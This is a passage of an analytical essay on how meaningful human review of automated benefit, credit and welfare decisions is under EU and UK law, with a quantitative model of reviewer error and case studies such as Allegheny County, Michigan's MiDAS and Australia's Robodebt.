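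In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to an earlier stage. A bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score, and the agency could but would have had no duty to under the rules on automated decisions. A claimant might similarly argue that the benefits model's recommendation is the real decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it.

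The judges did not set a figure for how much reliance is too much, and the rate of agreement alone is a poor measure of it. A perfect reviewer at the benefits agency would agree with the model in 900 of the 1,000 cases and reject its 100 errors. If caseworkers approve 990, they have caught at most ten of those errors.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber maintained that a specialist team had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges found that in several of the cases the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side first. Any organisation that relies on human review may therefore have to produce evidence of what its reviewers did, as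 well as showing that it has a review team.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the word "meaningful" into legislation by defining a solely automated decision as one taken without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of characteristics such as a person's finances or reliability. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. The Act permits most automated decisions that significantly affect people if the organisation informs them and lets them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The test of meaningful involvement therefore mainly determines whether people get these safeguards, and less often whether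 the decision is lawful.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not the decisions are solely automated. The main provisions are *Article 14* and *Article 26*. Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. Experiments on reviewers give reason to doubt that awareness is enough to resist this bias.

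Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A reasonable reading of "support" would include enough time, because the other three achieve little without it.

For remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of facial recognition, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

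Sterz and colleagues criticise Article 14 for mixing concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as a proper understanding of the system's limits. Technical standards could fill in the detail, but according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive measurements of how well oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that a caseworker had attended a course on automation bias, but not that they had ever disagreed with the model for a good reason.

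### Three hard cases

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an article for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) found that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the diagnosis on a claim with the procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off the denials of mismatched claims in batches. Cigna disputed the report and described the software as simple matching technology, not AI. The reviews took place after treatment, so, as Cigna pointed out, they did not deny anybody care, but they could still leave patients with the bill.

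The doctors had the power to refuse, and presumably the medical knowledge to judge a claim, but they had no useful access to the patient's file. All 300,000 denials would have taken the doctors about 100 hours. At the same pace, a caseworker could get through the benefits agency's 1,000 recommendations in 20 minutes, the time the earlier cost estimate allowed for a single case.

A fast review is not necessarily a sham. If an insurance policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may have nothing to add, and Cigna's description of the process as simple matching is somewhat persuasive. But the decision then comes from the software and the policy, and a doctor's signature should not be used to imply that somebody considered the patient.

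A less obvious problem arises when reviewers must justify only their disagreements with the machine. Suppose a caseworker can approve a recommendation with one click but must write a half-page report to overturn it. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who expect to file a report after an override may let a doubtful output stand if they think they can't explain their objection well. The caseworker can still overturn the recommendation, so their causal power is intact, but the rule discourages them from using it, and claimants bear most of the resulting harm.

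The rule has some merit, because written reasons discourage careless reversals and help engineers find the model's faults. The agency could keep these benefits by asking caseworkers for a short reason whether they accept or reverse the recommendation. At two minutes a case, that would add about 33 hours a month, and caseworkers might start pasting in the same sentence. A stronger remedy would be to have them record their own view before they see the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues suggest this would put them in a better position to judge it.

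The last case is a careful, willing and powerful reviewer who is given the same wrong payroll figure as the model and so misses the error. A court might well call the review meaningful, since a competent person considered everything on file and made up their own mind. The review could therefore be legally adequate without protecting the affected person from harm, and Article 14 does little to prevent this. As Sterz and colleagues point out, its list of what overseers must be able to do covers the system's output but doesn't mention its input. Article 26(4) requires deployers to ensure that input data they control is relevant and representative, but a payroll feed can be both and still contain the wrong figure for one person.

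The Amsterdam court complained that nobody had heard the drivers. Hearing the people affected is not only courteous but can also correct errors, since the claimant could often supply the right figure.

### Does review just give the blame somewhere to go?

A reviewer without real power may do harm beyond failing to catch errors. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, while the technology and its makers keep their reputations. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but the operators, much like the caseworker with the wrong payroll figure, had bad information. A misleading indicator light had led them to believe that an open valve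 was closed.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world and argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies also give governments a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. In place of human oversight, Green proposes institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

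Sterz and colleagues reply that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. These are three of the four conditions for effective oversight, so on this account a reviewer who was powerless to prevent an error was not responsible for it either, and blaming that reviewer is a mistake. Several people can share responsibility, so managers who design a hopeless review job don't escape responsibility by appointing someone to do it. I find nothing wrong with the reasoning, but it offers little protection to a caseworker whose employer blames them anyway.

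Reviewers seem to sense the difference between real and nominal review. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. This result concerns how overseers see their own role, and outsiders may still blame them.

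Another reply is that Green's remedy is too slow for a fault in a system already in use. About 50 extra people a month are losing money at the benefits agency, and it can't wait for a public review before asking caseworkers to open the files. This justifies adding caseworker review as a stopgap, but it doesn't answer Green's demand for evidence, which the agency can collect while caseworkers review the files. The agency can also name a senior official who is responsible for the error rate, so that whoever approved the letters isn't blamed for a month with many errors.

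The blame objection is strongest against token review. It is fair to hold caseworkers partly responsible when they have time, information and authority. Green's claim that people mostly can't do the job is more serious, because better conditions might not fix the problem. That claim depends on the evidence about what reviewers catch.

### Why adding a person does not make a system low-risk

Neither US federal policy nor the European Commission allows human involvement to move a system into a lower risk class. If they did, organisations would have a strong incentive to add the cheapest reviewer available. OMB's 2025 memorandum merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting classes into a single class, high-impact AI. As in 2024, a system whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision stays in the class even with human oversight.

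The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reach a similar position for different reasons. The AI Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits, and a system's class depends on its intended purpose. Adding a caseworker does not change the benefits model's purpose. The Act also requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so a provider who used oversight to leave the class would no longer have a duty to make that oversight work.

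The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The type of human involvement can help a provider show that a system's task is this limited, but the provider cannot exempt the system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A tool that shows caseworkers the relevant legal provisions could qualify as preparatory, but a model that recommends stopping a particular person's payment could not, because the European Commission considers that a specific recommendation plays a decisive role. The exemption also does not cover systems that profile people.

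One exemption covers systems that look for patterns in past human decisions, provided that nobody changes those decisions without "proper human review". Under the draft guidelines, this review should be meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer should weigh the system's result together with the factors behind the original decision. The system should also give details of any discrepancy it flags, which is a useful standard for reviewers' screens in general.

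A provider has to classify a system before putting it on the market, when nobody knows how well the eventual reviewers will perform, so the classification shouldn't assume that their review will reduce risk. If it does, the deployer can take that into account later, when it measures the residual risk.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The high-risk rules for uses such as public benefits apply from 2 December 2027, and the European Commission says older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until the new rules apply to the system involved, Europeans who lose a benefit after a token review will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national administrative law.

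## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Researchers can test Green's claim that people are mostly unable to oversee government algorithms, but they have to count both the wrong outputs that reviewers leave in place and the right ones that reviewers overturn. A manager who reports only how many errors caseworkers corrected leaves out the right outputs they overturned.

### The errors left after review

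Call the share of wrong outputs e, the catch rate c and the false reversal rate f. Once reviewers have finished, the share of cases with a wrong outcome is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they introduce. At the benefits agency, where 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, e is 10%. If caseworkers catch 60% of those errors and reverse 5% of the right recommendations, they leave 40 wrongful stops and add 45 wrong reversals, in which the agency keeps paying someone who no longer qualifies. Total errors fall from 100 to 85. If the caseworkers catch only 30%, total errors rise to 115, which is 15 more than without review.

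| Arrangement | Wrongful stops left | Wrong reversals added | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All cases, c = 60%, f = 5% | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| All cases, c = 30%, f = 5% | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| 300 low-confidence cases only, c = 60%, f = 5% | 58 | about 12 | about 70 |

Whether the 30% reviewers have failed depends on how the agency weighs the two mistakes. Because of these reviewers, 30 more households keep money they are entitled to, but 45 payments continue that should have ended. The reviewers do more good than harm if one wrongful stop is more than one and a half times as bad as one wrong reversal (45 divided by 30). That condition seems easy to meet when a missed payment can lead to eviction and the agency can end a mistaken payment later. But wrong reversals also do harm, because the agency may demand the money back and leave the claimant in debt. In medicine,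 a wrong reversal can be the worse mistake, as when a doctor overrules a correct cancer alert. The agency should settle the weights before it sees any results, because afterwards it could pick whichever total looks better.

If the two kinds of mistake count equally, review lowers the total number of mistakes only when c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e, the number of right outputs for every wrong one. At the agency, that number is nine. The better caseworkers have a c/f of 12, so their review lowers the total, while the worse ones have a c/f of 6 and raise it. Before the fault appeared, only 50 recommendations a month were wrong, or one for every 19 right ones. Review by even the better caseworkers would then have raised the monthly total from 50 to about 68.

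The last row of the table uses the earlier routing example, in which 300 low-confidence cases contain 70 of the 100 errors. Reviewers of those cases see only about three right recommendations for every wrong one, so they do less damage for each error they correct. The total is lower than if they had reviewed every case, but more claimants wrongly lose their payments because nobody reviews the other 30 errors.

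In the formula, c and f are fixed, but in practice both change with what reviewers see first, how often errors turn up and what else reviewers know about the case.

### The pull of the machine's answer

Automation bias takes two forms, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calls errors of omission and commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a pilot relies on cockpit warnings and stops scanning the instruments. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker approves a wrongful stop to a claimant's payments with the claimant's payslips on the desk. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper link the bias to complex tasks and time pressure, and suggest that people who must answer publicly for their decisions are less prone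 to it.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a 2023 pilot study of mammography, the AI's suggestions were right 73% of the time. Radiologists caught only 28% of the wrong suggestions and overturned 22% of the right ones. That works out to about 36 wrong decisions in every 100, compared with 27 for the AI alone. When radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time.

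Automation bias probably explains only part of the drop from 78% to 28%, because the images the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people.

An experiment with Greek teachers avoids this difficulty. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which of the five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an algorithm had. The researchers had checked that GPT-4o makes marking mistakes of this kind.

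When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks ended up 1.4 points from the fair one on average if they believed a colleague had marked the work, and 1.6 points if they believed an algorithm had. The regression estimate of the difference is slightly larger, at 0.3 points or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. This asymmetry is bad news for the benefits agency because a wrongful stop is a harsh error. The effect of the label is modest, though. Even teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague removed only about half of a three-point error that they could have found by counting. Any mark already on the page seems to have influenced them, whoever had put it there. (The stakes were low too, since the pupil was imaginary and each completed survey earned a charity 50 cents.)

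Sending doubtful cases to people does not remove the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind an organisation would send to a reviewer. Seeing the AI's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions it had answered correctly. On the 76 it had got wrong, accuracy changed by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people adopted its wrong answer more often than not. The assumption in the bottom row of the table, that caseworkers catch 60% of the errors in low-confidence cases, may therefore be too optimistic.

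People who check face-recognition results are open to the same influence. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, a 2022 experiment, reviewers relied more on the algorithm's decision when a mask hid part of the face. Their accuracy fell, but they felt as confident as before. A blurred doorbell image also leaves less of the face to judge, so police operators may rely most on the algorithm in the very searches where their own check is most important.

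Some people make the opposite error and begin to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is right. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. An agency that has just told its staff about a new fault should expect some of it, which would show up as a higher false reversal rate.

### Why rare errors slip past

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only one trial in 100 did.

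Specialists also miss more problems when those problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the images over nine months so that cancers stayed at about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 images in one laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily practice and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The frequency of cancer was not the only difference, since the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. But if motivation mattered, it should have made them more careful in the clinic, where they thought they were examining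 images of real patients.

Searchers miss more targets when targets are rare. They might become worse at telling a target from a non-target, or they might demand stronger evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the evidence people demand but no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

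A reviewer who demands stronger evidence changes both rates in the formula, catching fewer errors but also making fewer wrong reversals. Suppose the agency's model returns to 50 errors a month, and the caseworkers have a catch rate of 60% and a false reversal rate of 5%. They would leave 20 wrongful stops in place and make about 48 wrong reversals, or about 68 errors in all. If they became more cautious but no better or worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and their catch rate fell to 40%, the standard model of such judgements predicts that their false reversal rate would fall to about 1.6%. They would then leave 30 wrongful stops in place and make about 15 wrong reversals, or about 45 errors. This caution is sensible if all errors count equally, and Evans and colleagues likewise think it is usually wise to doubt reports of very rare events. But ten more households a month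 would wrongly lose their income.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told searchers after every trial whether they had been right, probably because a long run of "correct, nothing there" teaches people to expect nothing. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks shift the other way: as true targets become rare, they start to count borderline cases as targets. Caseworkers who never learn how their decisions turned out might therefore start objecting to sound recommendations.

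Benefit files differ from X-ray images, and most of the experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, below the agency's rate of one in ten. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) did test the agency's rate. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. A caseworker on the fortieth file of the afternoon is surely prone to the same lapses, whatever the file contains.

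Noticing one error can briefly restore attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, and some of its work contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, though both samples are small. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing the results of the previous round did not lower their confidence.

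### A better system is harder to check

Improving a system can therefore weaken the review around it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying AI output can cost more as the AI becomes more accurate, because people miss a larger share of the remaining errors. Each correction costs more even if reviewers catch the same share of errors. If only ten of the benefits agency's 1,000 recommendations were wrong and caseworkers caught half of them, reviewing every case would cost about $2,660 per correction, ten times the earlier figure.

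Paying reviewers for accurate decisions also becomes more expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, models a reviewer who can either check an AI output or submit it unchecked. If the AI errs with probability p and careful checking catches an error with probability q, then checking raises the chance of a correct result by only p times q. Suppose a caseworker values the effort of checking at $5 and q is one half. The bonus for a correct decision must be at least $100 to make checking worthwhile when one recommendation in ten is wrong, and at least $1,000 when one in 100 is. As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the required bonus grows without limit.

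The result applies to payment that depends only on observed accuracy. Salaried caseworkers may read files carefully out of professional pride or sympathy for claimants, but their managers still face a milder form of the problem, because careful and careless caseworkers produce almost identical monthly figures when a model is nearly always right. Placing test cases with known answers among the real ones would help the agency identify who is reading carefully.

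A more accurate model is still better, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. A system that makes ten errors a month, none of them caught, harms far fewer people than one that makes 100 and has reviewers who catch 60. The practical danger is that an agency will count on a patched system's improved accuracy and also assume that reviewers still catch the same share of errors as when errors were common. The agency needs to measure the catch rate again after a patch.

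### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (measured by Hedges' g), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI.

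The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. One research team in the collection used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

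Most of those experiments used systems older than today's language models. A successor study by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first collection. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors, but the overall pattern is much the same as in the earlier experiments.

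A deployer that adds human reviewers to an existing system needs to know whether the system makes better decisions with them than without them. Most employers are interested in a different comparison, which is whether staff do better with an AI assistant, and on average they do. These studies suggest that adding reviewers often doesn't improve decisions when the system is better than the reviewers at the task. The benefits agency should therefore find out how well its caseworkers decide such cases without the model. If they would be right in 80% of them and the model is right in 90%, general review may well reduce the number of correct decisions.

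Two limitations weaken this conclusion. The pooled results don't give extra weight to the errors that hurt people most, and human review can reduce wrongful stops even if it raises the total number of mistakes. The experiments also usually gave people and the machine the same material, such as a hotel review or a photograph, whereas a caseworker can get more information, for example by ringing the employer.

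### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a real office where they knew more than the model. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If the risk that a child will have to leave home scores 18 or higher, the screen displays a notice that investigation is mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline.

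Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a glitch had fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real entries. Most of the resulting scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions up to December 2017. The glitch let them study errors that no ethics board would have let them introduce deliberately into a service for endangered children.

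Workers took the tool into account but didn't follow it blindly. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards 71%. They investigated 66% of all calls that the screen marked as mandatory. Of those it marked by mistake, they investigated 57% and declined the other 43%, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

A catch rate of 43% is respectable, but the workers also declined roughly a third of the cases that carried a correct mandatory flag. The gap between the two figures is what shows that they could recognise a bad flag, and it is not wide. (Declining a correct flag wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the county expected staff to weigh other things, such as what the caller had said or whether a recent investigation had covered the same family.)

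They did much better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The visits that followed support their judgement. Of the calls staff chose to investigate, social workers opened a case or provided services in more than half of the underrated ones and 15% of the others. For calls that should have been in the mandatory group, the investigation rate hardly changed with the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

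The workers were good at finding danger that the machine had missed, but only moderately good at clearing families it had wrongly flagged. When a benefits agency reviews recommendations to stop payment, its reviewers need to be good at clearing people who were wrongly flagged.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several plausible but untested reasons for the staff's success. Workers heard the call, which the model did not. They could open the original records, which were still correct. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The screen also showed only a score, without a summary of the inputs that might have discouraged them from looking further. If earlier experience was the main cause, the protection will fade as these workers are replaced by people who have always worked with a score.

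### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency also had human involvement, but the outcome was much worse. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, determined by itself that some benefit claimants had committed fraud. According to Government Technology, the agency acknowledged that the system had falsely accused about 20,000 people. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases in roughly that period, and that the state re-examined some of them and found 93% of those to be wrong.

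In about 28,000 further cases, the computer had identified the supposed fraud but staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had so far re-examined 14,454 of these cases and overturned 6,872 of those (47.5%). By then it had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone.

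The cases that reached staff were probably sounder to begin with, so the figures don't show that human involvement halved the error rate. Suppose that both groups had started with 93 false accusations in every 100. For the false share to fall to 47.5%, staff would have had to clear about 87 of the 93 while upholding all seven true ones. That is a catch rate of 93%, far above what radiologists or hotline workers managed when they could see a machine's verdict. It is also unclear whether "some level of staff involvement" means that a person read the file or only pressed a key.

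The count does show that nearly half of the re-examined findings were wrong, although a person had been involved in each. The agency's explanation suggests that the staff and the computer relied on the same faulty figures. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged wages that employers reported by the quarter. Averaging makes a person who worked for one month and was out of work for the next two appear to have earned money throughout. Staff who looked at the averaged figure would have seen the same apparent fraud that the computer flagged, whereas staff in Allegheny could reach the true entries in a few clicks.

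### Does review protect everyone equally?

An overall catch rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the benefits agency's 100 errors fall equally on two groups of claimants, and caseworkers catch 70% of the errors in one group and 50% in the other. The overall catch rate is 60%, but 25 people in the second group wrongly lose their payments each month, compared with 15 in the first. The reviewers have created a disparity that was not in the model's output.

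Caseworkers may accept a recommendation more readily when it fits what they already believe about a person. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, call this selective adherence.

De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, in which the economist Alex Albright found that the gap in detention between Black and white defendants widened after judges began to receive risk scores. This was partly because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores, which favoured release, more often when the defendant was Black. Each override may have looked like the independent judgement that reformers ask of human reviewers.

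Allegheny's hotline shows that this isn't inevitable. After the hotline began using the tool, the overall investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. For calls in the mandatory range, staff were about as likely to investigate in poor neighbourhoods as in richer ones.

Reviewers also vary in whether they lean towards leniency or severity. The Greek teachers let harsh marks stand when they came from an algorithm. In another study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, Maryland judges tended to discount recommended sentences that were too long because of a clerical error, but went along with those that were mistakenly too short for violent offences. An agency can't assume that its staff will err in either direction, and would have to look at their reversals to find out.

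Human reviewers may fail to screen out discriminatory advice from an AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's research centre, tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one designed to be fair. The fair version reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025), the research centre's own account of the study. The AI's recommendations therefore affected the outcome even with human oversight.

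Human reviewers may be unable to detect discrimination from individual cases, because it often shows only in the totals, as it did with the British police algorithm. A loan officer who sees one rejected woman with a middling income has little reason to suspect a pattern. Individual review is therefore a poor safeguard against a newly found bias unless reviewers know which group the system disfavors.

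### What improves review

The oldest attempts to help reviewers concern rare targets, and most failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to slow down and having two searchers work together. The only one that raised detection was adding short bursts of searching, in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, between long stretches without feedback. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts lead people to overestimate how common targets are.

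Simply adding test cases may help reviewers less. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cancers did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each image. Test cases are more promising for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it.

Warnings are easy to give, and some evidence supports them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a series of experiments from April 2026, found that a warning reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty AI. The participants were not experts, and the medical task was simulated. A benefits agency could reasonably warn its reviewers on their first day, but it would be unwise to count on the effect lasting after they have reviewed many files.

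Better displays seem to speed up reviewers more reliably than they improve their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of how people check an AI agent's work. The third tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Managers who judged the display by speed and staff satisfaction would have considered it a success.

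In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations and displayed confidence levels made no significant difference to the results of people working with AI. In the 2026 analysis, however, studies in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. This correlation doesn't settle whether explanations help reviewers, because the studies also differed in other ways. An explanation can also raise average accuracy by persuading people to accept a good system's advice, which would make them more likely to accept its occasional errors too.

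Splitting the work looks more promising. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two. This, too, is a correlation, but it fits what happened in Allegheny. At the benefits agency, the model could compare payroll records while caseworkers did what it can't, such as asking a claimant whether a job had ended. That kind of review brings in new evidence, so it could catch the wrong payroll figure that a second look at the same screen would miss.

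Sterz and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the model's recommendation. The experiments on teachers and face matching support this indirectly, since advice that people have not seen cannot sway them. Reviews take longer this way, because the reviewer has to decide each case from the beginning. Hiding the recommendation on the screen is also not enough at the agency, since the caseworkers know that every file in their queue is there because the model recommended stopping payment.

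The agency could avoid this problem by mixing in files that the model did not select, without telling caseworkers which ones they are. If it added 250 files of claimants who almost all still qualify, about 350 of the 1,250 people in the queue would be entitled to their money, or 28% instead of 10%. A file's presence in the queue would no longer reveal that the model had selected it, and "keep paying" would no longer be a rare answer. At 20 minutes each, the extra files would take about 83 hours a month. The experiments with bursts of common targets suggest that caseworkers would probably catch more wrongful stops but also reverse more correct recommendations, so the agency would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

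## Notice and appeal after the decision

Even the better reviewers at the benefits agency miss 40 of its 100 wrongful recommendations each month. The 40 claimants who lose their payments then depend on safeguards after the decision, mainly a notice and a right to appeal. Claimants don't have to do anything when a caseworker reviews their file before a decision, and they keep receiving money in the meantime. An appeal helps them only if they find out what has happened, contest it and manage without the money until they get an answer.

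### From wrong decision to remedy

A wrongly treated claimant needs notice of the decision, reasons for it, a way to contact the agency, a person who will reconsider the case, and a remedy that undoes the harm. Some claimants drop out at every step. If each step worked for 80% of the claimants who reached it, only about a third of all wrongly treated claimants (0.8 to the fifth power) would get the mistake corrected.

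Complaints from Australia show how each step can fail. In July 2016 the Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink welfare service, launched an online system to recover supposed overpayments, part of the scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about the federal government. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Ombudsman, examines what happened to people who complained.

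Ms B missed the notice because the department sent it to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. When she did not reply, the system assigned her a debt of $1,441.64, which a compliance officer later reduced to $267.51. The other steps are useless to claimants who do not receive a notice, and they may not learn of the deadline for responding until it has passed.

Useful reasons tell people what they can dispute. A benefits claimant can do little with "our model rates your case as high risk", but can answer "our records show that you earned $2,400 in March". Mr S, a casual security guard, did not have such reasons. He accepted the tax office's figure for his annual earnings because it was correct, without realising that the system would spread it evenly over time, including weeks when he had no work. His debt fell from $3,777.43 to zero after he supplied more detail.

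Almost everyone had difficulty making contact. Until 20 January 2017, the first letters did not include the compliance team's telephone number, so people called the general lines, waited a long time and often reached staff who did not understand the system.

Ms D asked online for a reassessment and, by her account, received a text message at 2 a.m. the next day upholding the debt. The hour suggests that no person had reconsidered it. A staff member later went through her payslips and cut the debt from $2,203.24 to $332.21.

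The remedy came too late for Ms C. She asked for a reassessment in early November 2016, and five weeks later a debt collection agency demanded the full $4,386.09. By the time the department reduced the debt to $507.55 in January, she had reported losing her job because of the stress. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that staff should not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to.

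The equivalent for a benefits agency is to keep paying until it has decided the appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court went further and required states to offer a hearing before they end welfare payments. However, continued payments also give claimants with weak cases a reason to appeal, and those who lose may have to pay the money back.

### What US federal agencies had to offer

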